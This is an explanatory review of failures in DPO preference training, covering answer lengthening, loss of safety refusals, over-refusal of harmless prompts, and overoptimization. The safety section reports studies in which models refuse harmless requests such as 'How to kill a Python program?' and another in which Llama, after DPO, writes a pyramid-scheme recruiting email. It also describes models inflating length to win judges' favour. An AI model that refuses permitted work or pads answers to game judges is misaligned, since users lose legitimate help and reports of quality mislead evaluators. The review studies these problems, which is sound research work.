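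DPO lengthened the answers of a 0.5-billion-parameter model by 96 tokens and those of an 8-billion-parameter model by 68. BA-DPO removed 45 to 51% of this increase while still summing log-probabilities. We can't tell from the data how much of the growth is due to biased labels because, as Ferrara and colleagues prove, the votes look the same whether longer answers really are better or all annotators share a bias towards them. BA-DPO's split between the two depends on where training starts and how it divides the preference between θ and the policy.

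After DPO, the smaller model's implicit reward predicted people's choices on new pairs with accuracy 13 percentage points higher when the pair included a long answer. BA-DPO reduced this gap to 2 points or less, which suggests that the model relied less on length to tell the answers apart.

Biased labels don't affect every feature equally. The annotators favoured Markdown formatting about as strongly as length, yet DPO made the smaller model's answers a third longer and raised its share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, which could be due to chance. The summed loss may be one reason, since extra tokens add to the sum and formatting has no comparable effect.

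The evidence best fits an explanation that combines biased preference pairs with summed log-probabilities. A length bias in the pairs pushes a model's answers to become longer or shorter, and the Olmo 3 case shows that this bias can be enough by itself. Summing log-probabilities probably amplifies the bias, but no experiment here isolates the sum's effect by holding the data and the rest of the loss fixed.

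### When the correction goes too far

Methods that limit length can also make answers too short. In Ferrara and colleagues' test, R-DPO at a published strength of α = 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. The share of answers using Markdown rose to 70%, so one superficial habit replaced another. With α = 0.005, answers stayed close to their original length, at 311 and 317 tokens for the two models, but the implicit reward now tended to be higher for the shorter answer in pairs that differed in length.

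SamPO had the opposite problem. It produced longer answers than DPO on MultiPref (for the smaller model, 421 tokens against DPO's 384), although it had produced shorter ones in all six of Liu and colleagues' cases.

Shorter answers can also be worse. R-DPO made the Llama-3 and Qwen2 SFT models' answers shorter than they were originally, and both models had lower length-corrected win rates than after DPO. Even DPO doesn't always lengthen answers. With DPO, Qwen2-7B-Instruct's answers grew from 373 to 437 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 but shrank from 359 to 321 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories. Measuring average length on only one set of prompts can therefore miss an opposite change on another.

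### Taking length out of the score

An ordinary win rate can hide verbosity because the judge often shares the training data's bias toward long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier comparison of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates under GPT-4 correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in an answer. They suspect that this bias also explains why DPO seems to reach its best performance so early. The model would quickly score higher by writing longer answers, even though it had learned little else.

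Ferrara and colleagues saw the same problem with a reward model as the judge. For the 8-billion-parameter model, its scores followed answer length closely:

| Method | Average answer (tokens) | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 310 | 4.85 |
| R-DPO | 317 | 5.73 |
| BA-DPO | 344 | 6.10 |
| DPO | 378 | 6.52 |
| SamPO | 383 | 6.70 |

BA-DPO's lower score could mean that its answers are worse than DPO's or only that they are shorter.

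A length-controlled win rate is meant to separate the two. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes the approach, which AlpacaEval 2 uses. It fits a regression that predicts the judge's choices from the models being compared and the difference in length, then removes the length term. In simplified form, the probability of a win is $\sigma(a+bd)$, where $d$ is the difference in length, $b$ is the judge's bias toward longer answers and $a$ is the model's advantage at equal length. With invented values of $a=-0.2$, $b=0.8$ and $d=1$, the model wins 65% of comparisons. Setting $d$ to zero lowers this to 45%, which puts the model behind its rival. The corrected scores are harder to manipulate with padding and agree better with rankings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous answers.

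AdapAlpaca, another method, compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length. Its developers argue that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, correcting for length may discount some information that is useful to the reader.

A length-controlled win rate also doesn't show whether answers have grown, so developers who want to catch verbosity have to measure length as well. DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate from 38.3% to 40.2%, while its average answer grew from 326 to 393 tokens.

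## Safety training that yields too few or too many refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime, and to answer the rest. Preference training can cause a model to comply with harmful requests that it used to refuse, or to refuse harmless ones, which researchers call over-refusal. A test containing only harmful requests can't detect over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score.

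### Trained to refuse, yet refusing less

Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse unsafe requests more often. They took 435 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe requests, and used 85% of them for training. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labeled each answer as a refusal or a non-refusal. The researchers always preferred a refusal to a non-refusal, and used a general reward model to choose between two answers of the same type. They then trained each model with DPO for one epoch at β = 0.1, or about a dozen updates.

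Although the loss fell, the refusal rate on the training prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The drops on held-out prompts were similar. The common trade-off between safety and helpfulness can't explain these results, because the researchers made no attempt to keep the models helpful.

The preference pairs caused the problem. Both models already refused most unsafe requests, so for over 70% of the prompts both answers were refusals. When one prompt asked Llama for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, both of its answers declined in nearly the same words and offered other help, but after DPO it wrote the email.

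This resembles the experiment in which training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely, because the difference between two refusals need not point towards refusing. The log-probability of the chosen answers fell by an average of 59 nats in Gemma and 48 in Llama. Breaking ties at random gave similar results, so the reward model's choices weren't the cause.

As a model gets safer, sampling produces more pairs in which both answers are refusals. If a model refuses a prompt 90% of the time, two independent answers will both be refusals in 81% of cases, and only 18% of pairs will contain one refusal and one non-refusal. At a 99% refusal rate, 98% of pairs will be two refusals and only 2% will be mixed. On-policy data therefore left the model little to learn from here, though it often works better than other models' answers.

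Razin and colleagues compared three remedies: adding an NLL term, replacing the pairs with human-labelled answers from a range of other models, and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, meaning the least similar answers.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma (nats) | Change in chosen log-probability, Llama (nats) | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
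| DPO on all pairs | -59.2 | -48.1 | fell sharply |
| DPO with an NLL term | +20.2 | +28.6 | did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled answers | +54.6 | +24.9 | did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% with the lowest CHES scores | -45.7 | -27.7 | rose more than with the NLL term |

All three prevented the loss of refusals. Each human-labelled pair contrasted a refusal with a non-refusal, so the success of those runs supports the diagnosis, although they also used a learning rate five times lower. The weight of the NLL term needed tuning, and the best value was 1 for Gemma and 0.1 for Llama.

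The filtered runs are the most surprising, because refusals became more common even though the chosen answers still lost a great deal of probability. Much of that probability presumably went to other ways of refusing. At β = 0.1, Gemma's average chosen reward would be about -5.9 in the run that damaged the model and -4.6 in the run that improved it. A developer who watched only this reward would probably have rejected both runs.

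Five percent of the training data is only about 18 pairs, so the filtered models also received much less training than the others. Less training could explain a smaller drop in refusal rates, but not an increase. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

Pairs with two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have the highest CHES scores. Training on either kind of pair alone lowered refusal rates as much as training on the full dataset did. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit of filtering by CHES score, without computing any scores, by discarding every pair whose answers are both refusals or both non-refusals.

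### Testing harmless requests

SORRY-Bench contains only unsafe requests, so the experiment doesn't show whether the filtered models also began to refuse harmless ones. The benchmarks XSTest and OR-Bench test for such refusals.

XSTest contains safe prompts with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python program?", and 200 prompts that a model should refuse. OR-Bench is much larger. It uses a language model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still look suspicious, then filters out those that remain harmful, which leaves about 80,000 prompts (OR-Bench-80K). About 1,000 of these, which several models tended to refuse, make up OR-Bench-Hard. A separate set, OR-Bench-Toxic, contains harmful requests.

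The two harmless sets give very different refusal rates. Pan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* that models seldom refuse many of the prompts in the large set because they resemble ordinary harmless requests. The hard subset is biased toward refusals because its developers chose prompts that models had refused. Neither rate estimates how often a model refuses real users, but comparing either one before and after training can show whether the model has become more cautious.

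The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. Many researchers search answers for phrases such as "I cannot". Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) warn in *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* that this can misclassify a model that often begins with "I'm sorry" and then answers the question. Other researchers ask a second model to judge whether the answer is a refusal.

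### Refusals lost to general preference data

A model can also refuse less often after training on preference data that has little to do with safety. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, asked whether the size of this drop depends on the last text used in the model's pre-training.

A version of OLMo-2-1B that had trained on 49 billion tokens was copied six times, and each copy trained on a further 500 million tokens from a different source. The sources were mathematics, synthetic educational material, writing about values and AI governance, safety text, and two collections of web text. The safety text consisted of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts.

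All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs at β = 0.1. The researchers repeated both stages with three random seeds. They counted an answer as a refusal if its first 300 characters contained one of ten stock phrases. A trained classifier gave the same label to 97 to 99% of the answers they checked.

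After SFT, the copy with web text refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell during DPO, and includes a model that skipped the extra pre-training. AdvBench and BeaverTails are sets of harmful requests, and the figures exclude test prompts that also appeared in the safety text.

| Harmful requests from | No extra text | Web text | Safety text |
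|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 21.6 | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 36.7 | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 55.0 | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 37.8 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

DPO reduced the average refusal rate to about 57% in the web-text model and 64% in the safety-text model. Tests after SFT had not shown this difference. The DPO training achieved little by comparison, since the web-text model ranked only 49.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, which is about chance.

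The loss also occurs with preference data other than UltraFeedback and training methods other than DPO. With about 20,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena as the preference data, the web-text model lost 9.1 points and the safety-text model lost 6.8. After reinforcement learning on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, they lost 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively, although both learned the task equally well. The arithmetic runs used no preference pairs, so likelihood displacement between near-identical refusals can't explain those losses. Lu and colleagues describe the loss as a side effect of training that never rewards refusing.

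Safety text protected refusals only when it came last. When filtered web text followed the safety text, the model lost 12.7 points on AdvBench, 44.2 on BeaverTails and 50.7 on XSTest. In the reverse order, it lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points. Text about values and governance gave no consistent protection, even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text.

These are small models at an early stage of training, and the losses would probably be smaller in a finished model. Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a version of the same model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. After DPO, the web-text copy still refused 99.7% of requests from AdvBench, 70.9% from BeaverTails and 84.7% from XSTest. The average is 85%, so its refusal rate can have fallen by at most about 15 points. The advantage of the safety text also nearly disappeared, because its 500 million tokens made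 up only about 0.01% of the model's pre-training.

The safety score of a larger model, Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, also fell in Ettinger and colleagues' evaluation, from 92.1 after SFT to 88.9 after DPO. The score averages several benchmarks that include both harmful and harmless requests, so the drop could reflect too few refusals or too many.

### A shift that affects every request

The safety text preserved unwanted refusals along with useful ones. In a separate set of generated answers, the safety-text model kept more of its refusals than the web-text model did, by 11.3 points on OR-Bench-Toxic and by 13.5 points on OR-Bench-Hard, where refusing is a mistake. The two models' answers differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as scored by a classifier. Lu and colleagues conclude that the training changed the model's general tendency to refuse but did not improve its ability to distinguish harmful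 requests from harmless ones.

Suppose training either raises the log-odds of refusal by 3 nats for all requests or lowers them by 3 nats for all requests.

| Request | Refusal rate before | After adding 3 nats | After subtracting 3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | 0.1% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| Harmless but suspicious | 20% | 83% | 1% |
| Harmful but ambiguous | 80% | 99% | 17% |
| Plainly harmful | 99% | 99.95% | 83% |

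Refusal rates change most for requests that fall between plainly harmful and ordinary harmless ones. This fits the OLMo runs, where refusals declined much less on AdvBench, whose requests are mostly blatantly harmful, than on XSTest. A developer who tests only the two extremes could therefore miss most of the change.

The shift isn't always so indiscriminate. When Lu and colleagues repeated the experiment with Pythia-1B, the safety-text model refused 69.1% of harmful requests after DPO and the web-text model refused 59.0%, but both refused about 38% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts. Lowering DPO's learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁷ also brought the two OLMo models' refusal rates on that benchmark close together, at 50.4% for web text and 51.4% for safety text.

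### Safety training that spreads to harmless requests

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues gave four chat models an extra round of DPO for safety. The original developers had already preference-trained all four. Each new prompt was a harmful request that the model had answered. The model's own unsafe answer was the rejected response, and a safe answer from Mistral 7B or Phi-3 Small was the preferred one. The pairs therefore had the clear contrast that was missing when Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost its refusals, and the models became safer.

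For Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, however, the refusal rate on harmless prompts rose steeply after about 2,000 pairs and exceeded 20% on both OR-Bench-80K and OR-Bench-Hard near 4,000 pairs. The rate stayed fairly stable for the other three models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two sizes of Qwen-2.5. The 70B Llama was also the safest of the four, so a comparison based only on harmful requests would have ranked it first.

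The researchers then trained two of the models on much larger datasets. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused up to 35% of the prompts in OR-Bench-80K and 70% of those in OR-Bench-Hard. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct remained stable even with 100,000 pairs.

The 70B Llama's scores on multiple-choice benchmarks barely changed, but when it had to write out its answers to knowledge questions, their overlap with the correct answers dropped sharply. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues think over-refusal may explain the drop.

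Kumarage, Mehrabi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safety Reasoning in LLMs*, found a more severe case. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to reason about five written safety policies before answering. SFT lowered the model's over-refusal accuracy, the share of harmless XSTest prompts it does not refuse, from 98.80% to 91.84%.

The DPO stage used 3,000 further prompts from BeaverTails. At first, the pairs were built in the usual way, by sampling several answers from the model and ranking them with a safety classifier. The chosen and rejected answers hardly differed in how well their reasoning followed the policies. After training on these pairs, the model's rate of safe answers reached 100%, but its over-refusal accuracy fell to 51.82%, meaning it refused almost half of the harmless prompts.

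They then made the rejected answers clearly worse by giving the model a misleading belief before it wrote them. DPO on these pairs left over-refusal accuracy at 80.67%, much better than with sampled pairs but 11 points lower than before DPO. On real unsafe requests from chat logs, the share of safe answers rose from 85.95% to 94.22%.

Pairs of similar safe answers thus made one model refuse less and another refuse far more. How the researchers ranked the answers may explain the difference. Razin and colleagues broke ties between refusals with a general reward model or at random. Kumarage and colleagues always preferred the answer that a safety classifier rated less harmful. Even slight differences within the pairs could have consistently favoured caution, and DPO would have amplified them. The experiments also differed in models, learning rate and use of written reasoning, so this explanation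 remains untested.

### Causes of over-refusal

Uniform wording in refusals may be one cause of over-refusal. The chosen answers in safety data often begin with much the same apology, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues suggest that a model could overfit to it and start using it everywhere. Their results show that uniform wording isn't enough by itself, because Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct didn't refuse more after training on safe answers from the same two models. It may not be necessary either, since the Mistral model over-refused after training on long passages of reasoning.

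A more basic problem is the lack of harmless prompts. If every prompt in the dataset is harmful, a model that refuses only harmful requests and one that refuses everything can have the same loss. As with wording, this gap in the data allows over-refusal but doesn't make it inevitable, since the Qwen model trained on the same kind of data stayed stable.

The amount of data clearly matters for the Llama models, but the experiments don't isolate its effect. The larger datasets for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct drew on additional sources, so they differed in content as well as size. The two largest models also trained at ten times the learning rate of the smaller ones, which may be why the 70B Llama began to over-refuse much earlier than the 8B version. The learning rate can't explain the contrast between the 70B Llama and the 72B Qwen, which used the same settings.

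The model family therefore made the biggest difference, and Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues found nothing in the developers' technical reports to explain why. One possible explanation, suggested by the OLMo experiment, is that the text a model sees late in pre-training affects how its refusals respond to later training, even when tests before that training show no difference. But that experiment used much smaller models and mostly measured the loss of refusals.

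### Training on borderline prompts

The obvious remedy for excessive refusals is to add harmless prompts that look harmful, each with a helpful answer as the chosen response and a refusal as the rejected one. Unlike a dataset of only harmful requests, these pairs penalize a model for refusing everything.

Pan and colleagues give a reason to concentrate on such prompts. They took a model's hidden embedding at the last token of each prompt and reduced it to two dimensions. Harmless, harmful and over-refused prompts formed separate clusters, and the over-refused ones often lay near the boundary between the other two. One borderline prompt asks for a humorous picture of a politician that respects the politician's rights. Llama-2-7B and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 both refused it.

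Their method, RASS, looks for more prompts of this kind. It first rewrites harmful prompts as harmless ones and picks out a sample that several models wrongly refuse. It then computes the average direction from harmful prompts to this sample in the two-dimensional space, and keeps the remaining rewritten prompts whose shift from their harmful originals best matches that direction. Pan and colleagues argue that training on these prompts reduces over-refusal more efficiently than training on a broad collection of prompts, many of which the model would answer anyway. The plots support this choice of prompts, but they don't prove that a prompt's position causes the refusal.

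Meta's developers included borderline prompts in the DPO data for Llama 3 and adjusted the mixture to balance unsafe answers against false refusals. They also found that pairing answers with nearly orthogonal embeddings was particularly effective, which is consistent with the CHES results. This is evidence that the approach is workable in practice, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the borderline prompts.

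Ordinary harmless prompts may not be a good substitute. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested how different proportions of safe requests in safety training affected the rate of unsafe answers, and they recommend including none. The test did not measure over-refusal, so it does not show whether a smaller number of well-chosen borderline prompts would have kept the 70B Llama from refusing harmless requests.

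## Pythia summarization models that got worse within one epoch

A model's answers can get worse during preference training without becoming repetitive, long-winded or overcautious. In overoptimization, the training loss keeps improving while judges prefer the answers less often. Researchers first studied this in RLHF, where a policy can exploit errors in the reward model. It also happens in DPO, which has no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained with DPO or one of two similar losses often wrote their best summaries after a quarter of one pass over the data.

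### Win rate against distance from the reference model

The study used Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and about 92,000 pairs from TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit summaries. After SFT, each model trained for one epoch with one of three losses and one of seven values of β. All three losses depend only on the margin $m$.

| Method | Loss | Effect of a growing margin |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log\sigma(m)$ | the loss always falls |
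| IPO | $(m-1)^2$ | the loss falls until the margin reaches 1, then rises |
| SLiC | $\max(0,\,1-m)$ | the loss falls until the margin reaches 1, then stays at zero |

The researchers measured quality by having each model summarize 256 held-out posts. GPT-4 Turbo compared each summary with the one in the dataset, seeing the two in random order, and a model's win rate was the share of comparisons it won. With 256 comparisons, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the pattern across many runs is more reliable than any single result.

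With all three losses, win rates first rose and then fell as the models' KL divergence from the reference model increased. DPO and SLiC gave similar curves for Gemma 2 2B, a newer model, on Anthropic's dialogues.

Rafailov and colleagues fitted the curves with a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had developed for RLHF:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

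Here $d$ is the distance from the reference model and $R$ is answer quality, which the researchers measured using win rates judged by GPT-4. The constants $a$ and $b$ come from the fit and are unrelated to DPO's β. A larger $a$ raises the curve, and a larger $b$ makes it turn down sooner once $d$ exceeds 1. The curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at $d=e^{a/b-1}$.

Suppose $a=14$, $b=7$ and $R$ is the gain over the starting model in percentage points. The gain is 14 points at a KL divergence of 1 and peaks at 19 points at a KL divergence of 7.4. It then falls back to 14 points at 25 and to zero at 55. With this formula, the gain always reaches zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

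The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the formula did. The data therefore support a hump-shaped curve, but not this formula in particular.

Runs that moved far from the reference model usually peaked at about 25% of the epoch, or roughly 180 updates and 23,000 pairs at 128 pairs per update. The learning rate rose for the first 150 updates, so quality began to fall soon after warmup ended. The timing is approximate because the researchers evaluated only four intermediate checkpoints per run. The main win rates also don't correct for length, so longer summaries may account for some of the early rise, as Park and colleagues suspected in their own DPO runs.

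Larger models did better. At the same β, the 1B model moved much further from the reference model than the larger ones did and began to decline almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. IPO generally kept models closer to the reference at the same β, while DPO and SLiC behaved alike.

The probability of the chosen answers also fell during training. SFT had trained the reference model to imitate these answers, so they resemble samples from it. For such samples, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is approximately $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. The average chosen reward therefore tends to fall as the policy moves away from the reference model. Win rates again rose and then fell as this drop grew, so the best summaries came with a moderate loss of probability.

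### Overoptimizing without a reward model

In RLHF, an answer that the reward model scores too highly affects the policy only if the policy samples it. DPO defines the implicit reward by the policy's own probabilities, so giving an answer too high a reward means making it too likely.

The preference data do little to prevent such errors. The 92,000 comparisons cover a tiny fraction of possible summaries, and the losses don't determine how much probability the model gives to the rest. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, infinitely many policies minimize the loss while assigning probability to answers that nobody compared.

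They illustrated this with a small recurrent network that chose one of three actions at each of three steps, giving 27 possible sequences. The network learned from three example sequences and then from one preference between two of them. With each of the three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to a few sequences not in the data. The results were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, although the DPO runs varied a lot.

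### Why the KL penalty can lose its hold

β is the weight of the KL penalty in DPO's derivation, but as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue, it can't limit the final policy when every label for a pair agrees. Small datasets often produce such agreement by chance. Suppose 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B. With unlimited labels, the best margin is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, and a larger β means that the probabilities have to change less to reach it. With a single label, the best margin is infinite. Even with three labels, all of them would favour A 51% of the time.

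IPO's fixed target avoids this. If the reference model gives two answers equal probability and everyone prefers the first, IPO raises the first answer's probability only to $\sigma(1/(2\tau))$, which is 62% for τ = 1 and 99.3% for τ = 0.1.

IPO's loss provably has a single best policy, whose distance from the reference model depends on τ. The proof assumes that every answer the reference model could write can also appear in the comparisons, and that training minimizes the loss over that whole distribution. A finite dataset of long answers covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many policies fit it equally well. This may be why IPO reduced overoptimization in the Pythia runs but didn't eliminate it.

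The argument about infinite margins describes where training would end if it continued long enough. In the Pythia runs, β clearly affected the KL divergence after one epoch. This is consistent with the argument, because β can affect how far a model moves in a limited time even if it doesn't determine the end point.

Quality fell before training had used any pair twice, so the models weren't memorizing labels through repetition, and infinite margins can't fully explain the early decline. Generalization is the more likely cause, because each update on one pair of summaries also changes the probabilities of many others.

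### A stronger penalty on rare answers

The KL penalty may be too weak even when it works as intended. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out that if rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the best policy can make a rare answer up to $e^{R/\beta}$ times as likely as it was under the reference model. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, that is a factor of about 22,000.

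Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which grows with the ratio of the two probabilities instead of its logarithm. This reduces the largest possible increase to roughly $1+R/\beta$, or a factor of 11 in the example. In the DPO loss, it means replacing the logarithm of the ratio with

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z,\qquad z=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

and capping the resulting margin.

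Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with four possible answers. Two are common, one decent and one useless. The other two are rare, one excellent and one useless, but the developer doesn't know which is which. If the reference model writes each rare answer 0.5% of the time, a dataset of 100 pairs has about a 13% chance of containing neither. The data then can't show which rare answer is excellent, and the learned reward may favour the useless one. The table shows the resulting policies for β = 0.1.

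| Answer | True reward | Learned reward | Reference model | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, decent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 40% | 93% |
| Common, useless | 0 | 0 | 49% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Rare, excellent | 1 | 0 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | 0.04% |
| Rare, useless | 0 | 1 | 0.5% | 60% | 3% |

DPO lowers the average true reward from 0.26 to 0.20, while χPO raises it to 0.47. DPO also makes both answers in the dataset less likely, including the decent one that judges preferred. This is another way likelihood displacement can arise, and here it is harmful.

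The guarantee for χPO depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. The measure of coverage is

$$C^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

The coefficient is 2 for a policy that always gives the decent answer, because the reference model writes that answer half the time, and 200 for a policy that always gives one of the rare answers. With $n$ pairs and a suitable β, χPO's shortfall in true reward relative to a policy π shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{C^{\pi}/n}$. If the data cover some good policy well, χPO will do nearly as well as that policy. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered policy the model could represent.

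This guarantee has demanding assumptions. The reference model must have written both answers in every pair, people's preferences must follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, the network must be able to represent the ideal policy, and training must find the best solution. The best β depends on unknown quantities, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from the data. The bound contains a factor of $e^{2R}$, which is about 7 when $R=1$ and about 22,000 when $R=5$. Huang and colleagues also prove that no method can offer the same kind of guarantee if preferences may be cyclic, with people preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

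The theoretical case for the NLL term is weaker. Earlier proofs that it prevents overoptimization require the set of possible policies to be convex, meaning that any mixture of two policies in the set is also in the set. Language models don't meet this condition. Huang and colleagues show that without it, the NLL term can fail in a construction much like the four-answer example.

They tested χPO on TL;DR with Pythia 1B and GPT-4o as the judge. The table shows win rates, averaged over three random seeds.

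| β | Epochs | DPO | χPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 55.8% | 56.5% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 50.3% | 56.1% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 38.0% | 48.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 14.7% | 50.6% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 3.4% | 52.8% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 0.5% | 51.6% |

At the standard setting of one epoch and β = 0.05, the difference between χPO and DPO is well within the margin of error. χPO helps when β is low or training runs too long, but even χPO lost more than 8 points over four epochs at β = 0.05. In runs with more frequent measurements, DPO peaked at about half an epoch.

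### An ensemble that favours agreement

Public preference datasets usually break the assumption that the reference model wrote the answers. UltraFeedback, for example, contains answers from GPT-4, whose probabilities developers can't see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) propose PEPO, a method that doesn't need these probabilities, in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*.

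PEPO splits the preference data into equal parts and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter, on each. It uses DPO's loss with a constant added to the margin, so that each adapter learns more cautiously from a preference. To generate text, PEPO scores each answer by the lowest probability that any adapter gives it, after a correction that makes the adapters comparable.

Suppose two adapters give answers A, B and C the following probabilities, and the correction makes no difference.

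| Answer | First adapter | Second adapter | Lower value | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 77% |
| B | 10% | 45% | 10% | 15% |
| C | 30% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Only one adapter favours B, so B gets little probability. An error caused by training on one part of the data should therefore have little influence, unless the other adapters share it.

The lower values add up to 65%, and the last column divides each by that total. For real answers, nobody can compute the total, so PEPO draws an answer from one adapter and keeps it with a probability equal to the lowest value any adapter gives that answer, divided by the value from the adapter that drew it. In the example, it would keep 65% of draws. The more the adapters disagree, the more draws it needs. Barla and colleagues also offer an approximation that needs less computation and combines the adapters token by token.

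Like χPO, PEPO has a guarantee that depends only on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match. The proof still assumes Bradley-Terry preferences and bounded rewards, and it gives each prompt-answer pair a separate value in a finite table. It therefore leaves out the generalization between similar answers that probably caused the Pythia models' early decline. The evidence that PEPO works for language models comes from experiments, in which it improved on DPO for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and for Yi-34B.

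### Five epochs of DPO

Najafi and Fyshe tested longer training on newer models in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (October 2025). They trained four models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters for five epochs on about 73,000 preference pairs, mostly from UltraFeedback. Two judge models compared each trained model's answers with its answers from before preference training, and the win rates are corrected for length.

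At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate for SmolLM2-360M fell from 71.8% to 53.2%. For Llama-3.2-1B, it fell from about 44.7% to 11.8%, but at β = 0.05 it reached 51.4% late in training. Llama-3-8B did better, with a peak of 64.5% at β = 0.01.

These results fit the Pythia findings on model size and β, but the difference in learning rates complicates the comparison. Najafi and Fyshe ran DPO on Llama-3.2-1B at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times the rate in the Pythia study. They trained only an adapter, which usually calls for a higher rate, but the high rate may still have caused some of the collapse. DPO can be much more stable, as it was when Li and colleagues tripled its training on Llama-2-7B.

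Najafi and Fyshe compared DPO with their own method, MMPO, whose win rates hardly depended on β. They attribute this to the way MMPO normalizes its scores, but the loss they publish suggests a simpler reason. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers, each plus a constant that depends on the reference model. The loss is

$$-\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big)-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)=-s_w.$$

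Combining the two terms cancels out the rejected answer and leaves ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. β changes only a constant that does not affect training. The experiment is therefore best read as a comparison between DPO and SFT on the same chosen answers.

On Llama-3.2-1B, MMPO reached 62 to 67% within two epochs and then fell to between 51 and 54%. Repeating the same answers five times can therefore hurt a model even without a preference loss. DPO's fall to 11.8% is much larger, so repetition alone is unlikely to explain it.

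### Stopping early

Early stopping doesn't require a new loss function, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention it as a standard way to limit overfitting. In the Pythia runs that peaked a quarter of the way through, it would have kept the best model and saved most of the computation.

The peak is hard to recognize. Barla and colleagues warn against relying on validation loss because it is only loosely related to the quality of a model's answers. In the Pythia runs, neither loss nor ranking accuracy was clearly related to win rate among models of the same size. Ranking accuracy also misled Najafi and Fyshe, because on their validation data it was highest at β = 0.01 for every model, including the one whose win rate fell to 11.8%.

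A developer therefore has to sample answers at several checkpoints and have them judged. Small test sets make this unreliable, because a 3-point drop on 256 prompts could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 1 point takes about 2,500 prompts.

There may be no single best moment to stop training. In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues found that performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of preference data, in some cases at less than half the size of the 7B model's final dataset. Stopping at the earliest peak would miss improvements on other tasks, while training until the last one would lose some of the early gains. Any stopping point is therefore a compromise that depends on how much each task matters to the developer.

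A peak on one benchmark can also have a cause other than overoptimization. Preference data usually mix several subjects, and training on pairs that improve conversation may gradually reduce accuracy in mathematics. In that case, changing the mix of data could help more than stopping early.

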